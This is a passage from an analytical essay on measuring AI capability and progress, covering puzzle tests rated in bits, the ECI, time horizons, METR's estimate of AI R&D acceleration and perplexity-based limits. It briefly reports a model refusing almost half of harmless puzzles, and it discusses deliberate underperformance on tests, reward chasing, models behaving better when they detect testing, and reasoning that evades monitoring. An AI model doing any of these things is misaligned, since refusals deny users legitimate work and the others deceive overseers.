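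SepaRank therefore measures a mixture of knowledge, reasoning, good judgment about one's own uncertainty, and skill at bluffing. Poker players need the same mixture, and Han and colleagues expect the ability to understand other minds to go with general intelligence. The high correlation with benchmarks fits that view for these 11 models. But if a developer trained a model to bluff, its score could rise without the model getting better at solving problems, as happened when Singh and colleagues trained a model on Chatbot Arena conversations. In the program version, the organisers could remove the incentive to bluff by running the program and using its output as the answer. For open-ended questions they have no such output, which is why they use commitments.

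### Puzzles whose difficulty comes from how they are made

All these contests produce relative ratings, and their problems change with the contestants. Another approach is to build puzzles whose difficulty can be calculated before anyone attempts them.

José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado created the C-test in 1998, which asks for the next letter in a series. A very simple computer generated each series, and the difficulty depended on the shortest program that would produce it. They also required every puzzle to have only one reasonable answer. The series a, b, b, c, c fails this requirement because the next letter could be c, if the rule is one a, two b's, three c's and so on, or d, if the rule is one a and then two of every other letter.

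The length of the shortest program is the Kolmogorov complexity that Legg and Hutter used to weight environments. It ignores running time. A short program that takes a century to produce its answer isn't an easy one to find. The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure in 1973 that counts both:

Kt(x) = the smallest value of ℓ(p) + log₂ τ(p), over all programs p that produce x

Here ℓ is the program's length in bits and τ is the number of steps it takes. Suppose one program for a series is 20 bits long and takes 1,024 steps, which gives 20 + log₂ 1,024 = 30. Another is 25 bits long but takes only 8 steps, which gives 25 + log₂ 8 = 28. The complexity is 28 bits, because the longer program's speed more than offsets its extra length.

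The formula is the logarithm of a search time. There are about 2^ℓ programs of length ℓ, so someone who tries them systematically, running each for τ steps, needs about 2^ℓ × τ steps to reach the right one. The base-2 logarithm of that number is ℓ + log₂ τ, so each extra bit of complexity doubles the search time.

The original C-test used a bare computer with no knowledge of the world. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) replaces that computer with a language model, so the programs are English phrases. The series H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F, N, N would need a long program on a bare computer, but a language model needs only a phrase such as "first letter of the chemical symbol of each element".

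To make a puzzle, Gemini 3.6 Flash invents a rule and works out the series. It then looks for rival rules that fit the visible terms but continue differently. For example, repeating H, H, L, B, B, C fits the first six terms of the chemical series but gives the wrong seventh term. The procedure reveals more terms until no rival that still fits is about as simple as the true rule.

Next, Qwen3-14B, a smaller model with 14 billion parameters, certifies the puzzle. It is given the visible terms and a hint, and has to produce the terms that follow. It only needs to carry out the rule, not discover it, so it can certify puzzles it could never solve. The procedure tries many hints, from nothing to the full rule, and keeps the one with the lowest total cost.

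A hint counts for more bits the less predictable it is. If Qwen3-14B, given the series, assigns a hint a probability of one in 1,024, the hint counts for 10 bits. The logarithm of the number of tokens (pieces of text) that the model processes replaces running time. A series that the model can continue without a hint, using 256 tokens, has a difficulty of 8 bits.

The rating is an upper limit on the puzzle's difficulty, because somebody might find a smaller hint, and the puzzle could then turn out easier than its rating. But unlike item response theory, this method can rate a puzzle before anyone has solved it.

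### Results on twelve AI models

Of 151 rules, 51 passed all the checks and became certified puzzles. Twelve AI models attempted each puzzle three times and had to give the next five terms without a mistake. Calculated difficulty had a rank correlation of −0.79 with success, so it predicted fairly well which puzzles the models would fail.

However, the number of characters in the original rule, a cruder measure, did nearly as well. Its correlation with success was −0.68, compared with −0.79 for the more elaborate measure. Leaving running time out of the elaborate measure changed its correlation only to −0.78. The elaborate measure was most useful on the harder half of the puzzles. Among the six strongest models, its correlation with success there was −0.48, compared with −0.31 for the number of characters.

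A model's ability on this scale is the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. That difficulty is midway between the values in the table's two columns.

| AI model | Success falls to two-thirds at (bits) | Success falls to one-third at (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 129 | 190 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 119 | 182 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 116 | 171 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 116 | 165 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69 | 105 |
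| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8 | 11 |

Across the ten models that have an ECI score, these abilities had a correlation of 0.76 with the ECI. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.94. One exception is Fable 5.1, which is slightly ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on the ECI but well behind it here because of refusals. At first it refused almost half the attempts, perhaps because its safety filters mistook the cryptic series for attacks. Hernández-Orallo then used a version that passes refused requests to another model. That model seems to have answered about two-fifths of them, so the score in the table is only partly Fable 5.1's own.

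The hardest certified puzzle is at 380 bits, twice the level at which GPT-5.6 Sol's success falls to one-third. A small model can evidently certify puzzles much harder than a much stronger one can solve. But only ten of the 51 puzzles are above 190 bits, so the top of the scale would separate future models poorly until someone adds more hard puzzles. The examiner must also be able to follow the rule, so its ability limits what it can certify. A version of Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters certified only 32 puzzles, none above 190 bits.

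### What does a scale in bits add?

A scale in bits has a natural zero, where a solver has nothing to search for. Its unit also has a meaning outside the test, because 20 more bits make a systematic search about a million times as long. Neither the zero nor the unit depends on which other minds take the test. Hernández-Orallo describes the scale as a ratio scale, which in Stevens's classification would allow statements such as "twice as able".

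We can test this claim by changing the model that calculates the difficulties. On a true ratio scale, this should multiply every ability by the same number. Replacing Qwen3-14B with the 8-billion-parameter model made abilities about 1.46 times as large, with no clear sign of a shift in the zero point. This supports a common zero, but it also shows that the size of a bit depends on the model used to measure difficulty.

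The unit is also harder to interpret than it sounds. Good solvers don't search blindly through every possible rule, so a puzzle with 20 more bits doesn't take them a million times the effort. Some bits may not measure anything that intelligence helps with. For example, if a rule is "the digits of π, starting from the 8,371,204th", the starting point alone adds about 23 bits. The only way to find it is to look through the digits, which a fast computer would do better than a brilliant person working by hand.

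The test is also narrow. It covers only series, in English and mostly from Western culture, so, like Insa-Cabrera and colleagues' test, it can't support a general rating alone. Hernández-Orallo suggests extending the method to small games, where the difficulty would come from the complexity of the winning strategy rather than the rules.

### Open research problems as tests

No examiner has to invent an open problem, and nobody can have leaked its answer. In mathematics, answers can also be easy to check, because a computer can verify each step of a formal proof. Some open problems fit the format of The Token Games. For example, the Collatz conjecture is that if you take any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. A few lines of code can check a proposed counterexample that ends in a loop that never reaches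 1, without giving any clue about how to find one. If the conjecture is true, no counterexample exists, and every mind that attempts the puzzle will fail.

Such tests have a weakness, because nobody knows how hard an open problem is until someone solves it. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than the total for 1992 to 2025. The list ranks problems by how often papers mention them, so mathematicians had not simply overlooked these. Anyone who had judged their difficulty by how long people had failed to solve them would have greatly overestimated how hard many of them were for AI.

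The count is strong evidence that the best AI systems can do mathematics that people could not, but it is hard to convert into ratings. The first solution usually becomes public, and after that the problem can't test anyone else fairly. The count also doesn't distinguish a system that failed to solve a problem from one that never tried, and it depends on how much money and computing time people spent on the attempts.

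A fairer design would give several systems the same unsolved problems at the same time, with equal budgets and no access to each other's work. *FrontierMath Erdős* did this, but its conjectures were too hard to rank four of the five systems against each other. The organisers would have needed easier problems but had no reliable way to pick them.

AI models may be able to help choose the problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra chose 100 open conjectures that it gave itself at least an even chance of solving. Thirteen dropped out, partly because some already had solutions. For the rest, its estimates were useful for ranking the problems but badly wrong as probabilities. An organiser could use such forecasts to order problems by difficulty, but not to set their ratings in advance. Some of the conjectures also called for similar proofs,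 so a system that finds one good idea may solve several and appear more capable than it is.

Outside mathematics, checking an answer can take longer than finding it. An AI system might propose a cure for a disease in an afternoon, but testing it would take years of clinical trials, and newer systems would have replaced the one that proposed it by the time the trials ended.

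## Can differences in score measure how fast AI is improving?

A ranking of AI models can't show whether progress is speeding up, because that requires comparing the sizes of improvements. Forecasters usually compare them using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) or METR's time horizon. The issue became more practical in late 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic began to debate limits on their models' capability, which would require a way to measure it.

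### The case for reading speed off the index

Ho and colleagues found that the best AI models improved by about 0.6 units a year on their original scale, which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They extended this trend to forecast future models. They also compared the scores with the computing power used to train each model, and estimated that better software cuts the computing power needed to reach a given capability about sixfold each year, or by half every 4.6 months.

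If progress speeds up, the line should bend. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could reliably detect a doubling of speed within two to three months, which would be a useful warning if AI systems began to automate AI research. But researchers know the true ability of every simulated model, while with real models a bend in the line can also come from a fault in the scale.

Epoch AI states the assumption this requires, that the ECI is linear. In theory, a gain from 100 to 110 is then as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. The size of a point is arbitrary, so the slope of scores over time has no meaning by itself, but a change in slope is supposed to mean faster or slower progress. In Stevens's terms, Epoch AI treats the ECI as an interval scale.

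The trend has been regular enough to help forecast the index. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150. Epoch AI had found that the best models' scores had risen by 15 points a year since 2024. At that pace, the top score would reach about 166 by September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra was released and scored 166. One match could be luck, so a more systematic test is better evidence.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes such a test. Its researchers fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a "singularity" curve that reaches infinity on a particular date, to the early part of the data and measured how well each curve predicted the later part. They then added one more observation and repeated the process. They judged the curves mainly by their error up to six months ahead. The best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models (which write out their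 working before they answer) and one for all other models. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the test doesn't establish a precise rate of growth.

These checks show that past ECI values help predict later ones. The results would be just as good if each point stood for a little less ability than the one before, as long as the trend stayed smooth.

Using a general score to forecast performance on a particular task takes a second step. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared two approaches on past data. One predicts AI agents' scores on a task directly from a model's release date or training computation. The other first predicts a general score, such as an Elo rating or the first principal component of many benchmarks, and then converts it into a score on the task. The two-step approach can work even if the general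 scale is distorted, because the conversion is fitted to past results, but the general score must still change smoothly over time.

### Where the size of a point comes from

The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, posted on the EA Forum in 2026, argues that forecasters cannot rely on the intervals of any current measure. Winning odds are real units, but they measure only winning, which in chess is most of what people mean by being good. If one AI model beats another in 99.9 per cent of programming contests, its odds are about 1,000 to 1, but nobody would conclude that it is a thousand times better at programming.

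In the essay's example, Alice is 10 per cent more productive than Bob. An employer who can detect differences of 1 per cent will nearly always prefer Alice, so a rating based on job offers would put her far above Bob. An employer who can only detect differences of 50 per cent will choose between them almost at random, so their ratings will be close together. The gap in rating changes a lot between the two cases, although neither person's productivity has changed.

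Another problem with the ECI is that its link function, the curve relating capability to benchmark score, determines the intervals between ECI scores. For a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 27 to 50 per cent on the logistic curve takes one unit of capability, and going from 88 to 98 per cent takes 1.9 units. On a straight line that stops at 0 and 100, the first gain is 23 points and the second is 10. So the second improvement is nearly twice as large as the first on the logistic curve, but less than half as large on the straight line.

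The data don't show which curve to use. According to the y-axis essay, Ho and colleagues tried both curves, which explained 86.4 and 86.8 per cent of the variation in scores. This uncertainty matters most for comparisons between individual models. It affects the overall trend much less because, with a wide range of benchmarks, many scores fall near the middle of some benchmark's curve, where the two curves are similar.

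However, a graph can look straight even if the intervals between scores aren't equal. Replacing each model's ECI with its rank among all the models produces a similar graph, because the ranks correlate with the original scores at about 0.97. But ranks are a bad measure of speed. A company could release a hundred small upgrades instead of one large one and appear to progress much faster, even if it ended up with the same model. To reduce this problem, Epoch AI included versions of its forecasting tests that filled in daily values between releases.

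The most doubtful assumption, according to the essay, is that every benchmark's curve has the same shape apart from its difficulty and slope. Under that assumption, a rise from 27 to 50 per cent is always the same gain as a rise from 50 to 73 per cent on the same benchmark. Real benchmarks fit this only roughly. If each benchmark's curve can have its own shape, the results still rank the models but no longer determine the gaps between them. Choosing benchmarks with identical slopes would restore the Rasch model's constant log-odds, but those would still be the odds of answering benchmark questions.

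Before anyone calculated the gaps, many people were more impressed by the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 than by the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5. In the original fit by Ho and colleagues, the second jump was possibly twice as large as the first. They suggested that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the change feel smaller, or that sparse data had made the early estimates unreliable. Either could be true, but the comparison gives little support to the idea that equal steps in score are equally impressive. The current index mostly covers models since GPT-4, so it no longer allows this comparison.

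### Did AI progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards, but warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. It also points out that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40 per cent in October 2024. The first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Since then, according to Epoch AI, the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

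The y-axis essay suggests that the two measures may appear to confirm one event because the measures themselves changed at about the same time as the models. Researchers build new benchmarks to distinguish between current models. From 2024 they published many that tested mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are good at. An index built from such tests increasingly measures the skills that are improving fastest.

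Suppose reasoning skills always improve by 15 points a year and other skills by 5. An average that weights them equally rises by 10 points a year. If new tests raise the weight of reasoning to three-quarters, the average rises by 12.5 points a year, even though neither kind of skill has sped up. For the average to speed up from 8 to 15 points a year in this way, the weight of reasoning would have to rise from 30 to 100 per cent, which is hard to believe. But if reasoning improved by 25 points a year and other skills by 2, a rise from 26 to 57 per cent would be enough. A change in benchmarks can therefore explain more of the acceleration if the skills were improving at very different rates.

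METR's tasks may have a similar join between two kinds of task. The shortest quarter or so are single steps in software work, and most of the rest are longer projects. If a project has ten steps and fails when any step fails, raising the success rate on each step from 90 to 95 per cent raises the project's success rate from 35 to 60 per cent. The same improvement therefore looks much bigger on the long tasks, and the measured trend bends at about the point where models have mastered the short ones.

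Some evidence supports this account. Benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier ones. A strange result from METR's data also suggests that one curve doesn't fit both kinds of task. Changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to passes lowers its time horizon by about 25 per cent, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and crosses 50 per cent at a shorter task length. According to the essay, none of this is conclusive, because newer benchmarks could be steeper and progress could have sped up too.

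Epoch AI's cross-checks cover four measures. Progress sped up on the ECI, on the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and on an index built from individual mathematics questions. It did not speed up on WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning tasks with the shallow slope. Each side has an explanation for WeirdML:

- Epoch AI notes that WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no external tools, which developers have not concentrated on in training. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration could go undetected.
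- The essay notes that WeirdML is a single benchmark, with no join between older and newer tests at which a false bend could appear.

The mathematics index has such a join. Only one of its benchmarks dates from before 2024, and its slope is 30 to 40 per cent lower than those of the others. The three measures that show progress speeding up are therefore weaker evidence than three independent ones would be. They also cover mostly mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. Epoch AI cautions that progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

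The finding that reasoning models improved quickly at this kind of work is hard to dismiss, but it is less clear whether their general ability also improved quickly. A better test would use a fixed set of tasks outside mathematics and programming, on which models from 2023 and 2026 both score above zero and below the maximum. Epoch AI says it would like more such benchmarks.

### A straight line and an exponential from the same results

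AI progress since 2024 looks steady on a graph of the ECI and explosive on a graph of time horizons, but the two graphs are compatible. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon doubles three times each year, becoming eight times as long. The table starts from a hypothetical model with a score of 130 and a horizon of 15 minutes.

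| Year | ECI | Gain in the year | Time horizon | Gain in the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | | 15 minutes | |
| 1 | 145 | 15 | 2 hours | 1.75 hours |
| 2 | 160 | 15 | 16 hours | 14 hours |
| 3 | 175 | 15 | 128 hours | 112 hours |

Both scales give the same ranking, and a formula converts one into the other. Whether progress is steady or accelerating depends on which one is closer to an interval scale of ability.

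The time horizon has a true zero and a familiar unit, but treating differences in minutes as amounts of progress leads to odd conclusions. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 719 minutes. The difference is 426 minutes, so by this measure one upgrade was a greater advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Estimates at this level are imprecise, but any trend that doubles between releases will produce the same kind of result.

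The y-axis essay suggests that AI time horizons grow exponentially because they are measured in human time. As a problem gets harder for someone, the time they need is multiplied by a constant with each step in difficulty. Studies of how long people take to answer test questions fit this pattern fairly well. METR also found that its own engineers were about ten times as fast as hired professionals on tasks from METR's code. The engineers were faster mostly because they knew the code better, so few would call them ten times as able. If human time is exponential in difficulty, a steady rise in an AI system's ability will produce an exponential rise in its time horizon.

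Economic value doesn't follow the horizon closely either. It is reasonable to think that an AI system that can do tasks twice as long might be worth twice as much, whatever its intelligence, because employers pay for labour by the hour. But while horizons rose from about one hour to about five, METR's studies of programmers first found that AI slowed them down by 20 per cent and later found, with heavy qualifications, that it sped them up by 20 per cent. The essay concludes that revenue, wages and employment may be the least bad measures of AI progress, because people care about them directly and don't have to convert them into anything else.

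### Claims that need only a ranking

Many useful statements about speed don't depend on how much ability a point represents. If one company's model reaches an ECI of 150 in August and a rival's reaches it the following February, the rival is six months behind. Squaring every score, or replacing the scores with time horizons, would change the number both models reached but not the six-month gap.

Forecasters can also compare how long two companies took to get from the same lower level to the same higher one. If one went from 140 to 150 in eight months and the other took twelve, the first moved through that range faster on any scale that ranks minds in the same order. But to say that one company has sped up, forecasters have to compare its progress from 140 to 150 with its progress from 150 to 160, which requires knowing how the two ranges compare in size.

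The estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold each year depends only partly on the scale used. If two models are equally capable and one took a sixth of the computing power to train, that ratio is meaningful on any scale where they score the same. But Ho and colleagues had few such exact matches. They got their figure by attributing part of the overall gains to software and part to computing power, so it still depends somewhat on the scale. A sixfold gain in efficiency also doesn't make a model six times as capable when the computing power stays the same.

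Statements that one new model is "a bigger leap" than another require an interval scale, as do most claims that progress has slowed, doubled or stalled.

### Anthropic's index and METR's estimate

Anthropic's private version of the index, the AECI, is on a different scale from the public ECI. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, has an AECI of 174.6 and an ECI of 164.

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it fitted a line with a bend in it to test whether progress had sped up. The slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86, with the bend at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of about 4.3, with the bend at Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out only two months before Mythos Preview. The second estimate depends almost entirely on one model and its release date. If Anthropic had announced the same model two months later, the slope after that bend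 would have been roughly half as steep.

Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the earlier trend of 13.6 points a year, which put it about five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was only one point above the trend, so the jump did not continue. One possible reason is that Mythos Preview belonged to a larger class of model, since moving to a larger size can produce a single jump without making later progress any faster.

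More evidence came by November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed a study of more than eleven weeks inside the company, with interviews and access to internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

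The estimate relies partly on the AECI. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR found the AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR thought Anthropic's earlier scores might be too low, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

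These ranges account for noise and choices of method, but they assume that a point represents the same amount of ability everywhere on the index. If a point near 170 represented half as much ability as a point near 140, growth 1.9 times as fast in points would not be an acceleration in ability. If it represented twice as much, ability would be growing 3.8 times as fast. METR also noted that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated.

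METR had other evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress, which could support the conclusion without an index. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders can't judge how much that evidence adds. METR guessed that perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up came from AI's help with the research, and was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the speed-up.

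News coverage left out some of the qualifications. AP (2026) reported in its opening summary that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without limiting the claim to well-specified tasks. This matters because METR is unsure how performance on such tasks relates to ability in the wider world.

These estimates affect policy. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Because the threshold is stated as a multiple of past speed, any doubt about the intervals between scores also applies to judgments about whether a model has crossed it.

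### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed a measure that doesn't use benchmarks. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki argues that much of an AI model's ability comes from learning to predict text, and that companies should track how well their models do it. Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of a huge body of text. Later stages, including reinforcement learning, reward it for solving problems and behaving well. Perplexity measures the model after pretraining:

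log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ)

Here N is the number of pieces in a text the model has not seen, and p(xᵢ) is the probability it gave to each piece that actually came next. Its perplexity is 4 if it gives every correct piece a probability of one in four, and 2 if it gives each a probability of one in two. Lower perplexity is better. Log-perplexity is also called pretraining loss.

Perplexity has advantages over an index. It doesn't depend on a panel of tests that somebody has to keep replacing, and it takes much longer to reach a ceiling. A company can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, so it can give early warning of abilities that nobody has yet thought to test. It also has a definite unit, the accuracy of prediction.

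*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's test and that the company's latest models score below 0.8. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found a sharp bend in the trend. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The ECI shows nothing like a sevenfold acceleration over the same period, so log-perplexity and the ECI can't both be proportional to ability.

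Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart. The models became much more capable in that time, mostly through later training and the move to reasoning. Mowshowitz also reports philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the bend is a product of the measurement. The test text is a small sample of OpenAI's own code. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the company also changed how it divides text into pieces, which can affect the score.

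Scores from different companies are comparable only if they are measured on the same text and in the same units. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives a loss of 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Those numbers come from different tests, so they don't mean that Anthropic's model predicts text three times as well.

### When prediction and problem-solving disagree

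Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit by itself, because it leaves out reinforcement learning. Four OpenAI models show the problem. Their figures come from 机器之心's account of the reply.

| AI model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
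|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 is 22 points ahead on the index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A limit on loss set between 0.88 and 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3.

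This comparison is strong because it depends only on the order of the scores. The two measures put GPT-4.5 and o3 in opposite orders, and stretching either scale can't change that. Anthropic's models show a milder disagreement between the measures. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279, but their AECI scores rise from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5.

Loss can still be informative on average. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the perplexity of 19 open-weight reasoning models released over 18 months, then predicted each model's ECI from its perplexity and release date. Together, these explained 90 per cent of the variation in ECI. At a fixed perplexity, ECI still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. The type of test text, such as code or web pages, made little difference, which answers part of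 the worry about OpenAI's test.

Dividing 6.9 by 13.3 gives 52 per cent, with a range of 35 to 75. If closed models behave the same way, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. The interval problem affects this ratio less than most, because both trends cover a similar range of scores, so a distortion would affect them alike. The bigger uncertainty is how companies would respond. If pretraining were capped, they would put more money and talent into everything else, and progress at a fixed perplexity would probably be faster than it was when nobody had a reason to focus on it.

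### What could go wrong with a limit

A company usually wants its models to look as capable as possible, but if rules set a limit on measured capability, it would gain by making them look weaker. Perplexity is easy to worsen without harming the product, and customers don't choose a model by its loss, so a poor score wouldn't hurt sales. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's examples of ways to worsen it are changing the final phase of pretraining, adding training objectives, and using test text in an unfamiliar format. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable otherwise, but it has infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z because it gives that text zero probability.

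A low ECI is harder to fake, because the company would have to weaken the model its customers use, or make it underperform on tests and hide this from auditors.

| Measure | What it captures | How a company could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Arena rating | How often voters prefer a model's answers | Tune answers to voters' tastes, or test many variants and publish the best |
| ECI | A tendency to score well across benchmarks | Train on similar questions to raise it, or underperform on purpose to lower it |
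| Time horizon | The length of task, mostly in software, that a model completes half the time | Train on similar tasks, or give the model weaker tools during the test |
| Perplexity | How well a model predicts text after pretraining | Alter the end of pretraining so that prediction gets worse |
| Training computation | How much arithmetic one training run takes | Move work into other runs, or find more efficient methods |

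Some laws already use training computation as their measure. California and New York apply special duties to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable, used fewer. Because of the sixfold yearly saving, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train one year can be matched with about 1.7 × 10²⁵ the next, so a fixed threshold exempts more capable models every year.

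Kaplan also worries that a cap on pretraining alone would make models less safe by pushing companies to apply more reinforcement learning to smaller models. Flawed rewards can teach a model to chase its score instead of doing what its developers intended. In Anthropic's automated tests of four models that went through later training together, misbehaviour fell as size increased, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2. This evidence is preliminary, and Fable 5.2 was also the best of the four at noticing that it was being tested, which could make it look better behaved than it is. However, models with stronger pretraining can also do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor.

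A rule that no company may go beyond a certain level needs only a ranking, or ordinal scale, provided the level stays in the same place. The ECI doesn't quite meet that condition, because Epoch AI refits it when new results arrive, and a refit could move a model past the limit without anyone retesting it. An agreement to go at half speed, or to stop at evenly spaced levels, needs an interval scale. A general score could also miss a specialized model with one dangerous ability.

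Kaplan proposes that companies use several measures together. They would keep loss as an early warning and add a general index measured after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and records of how much AI research the AI systems do themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to letting independent evaluators work inside their companies. That access matters for any measure of speed because the newest models are not public. In November 2026, Anthropic's best internal model had an AECI of 186.3, nearly seven points higher than any model the company had released.
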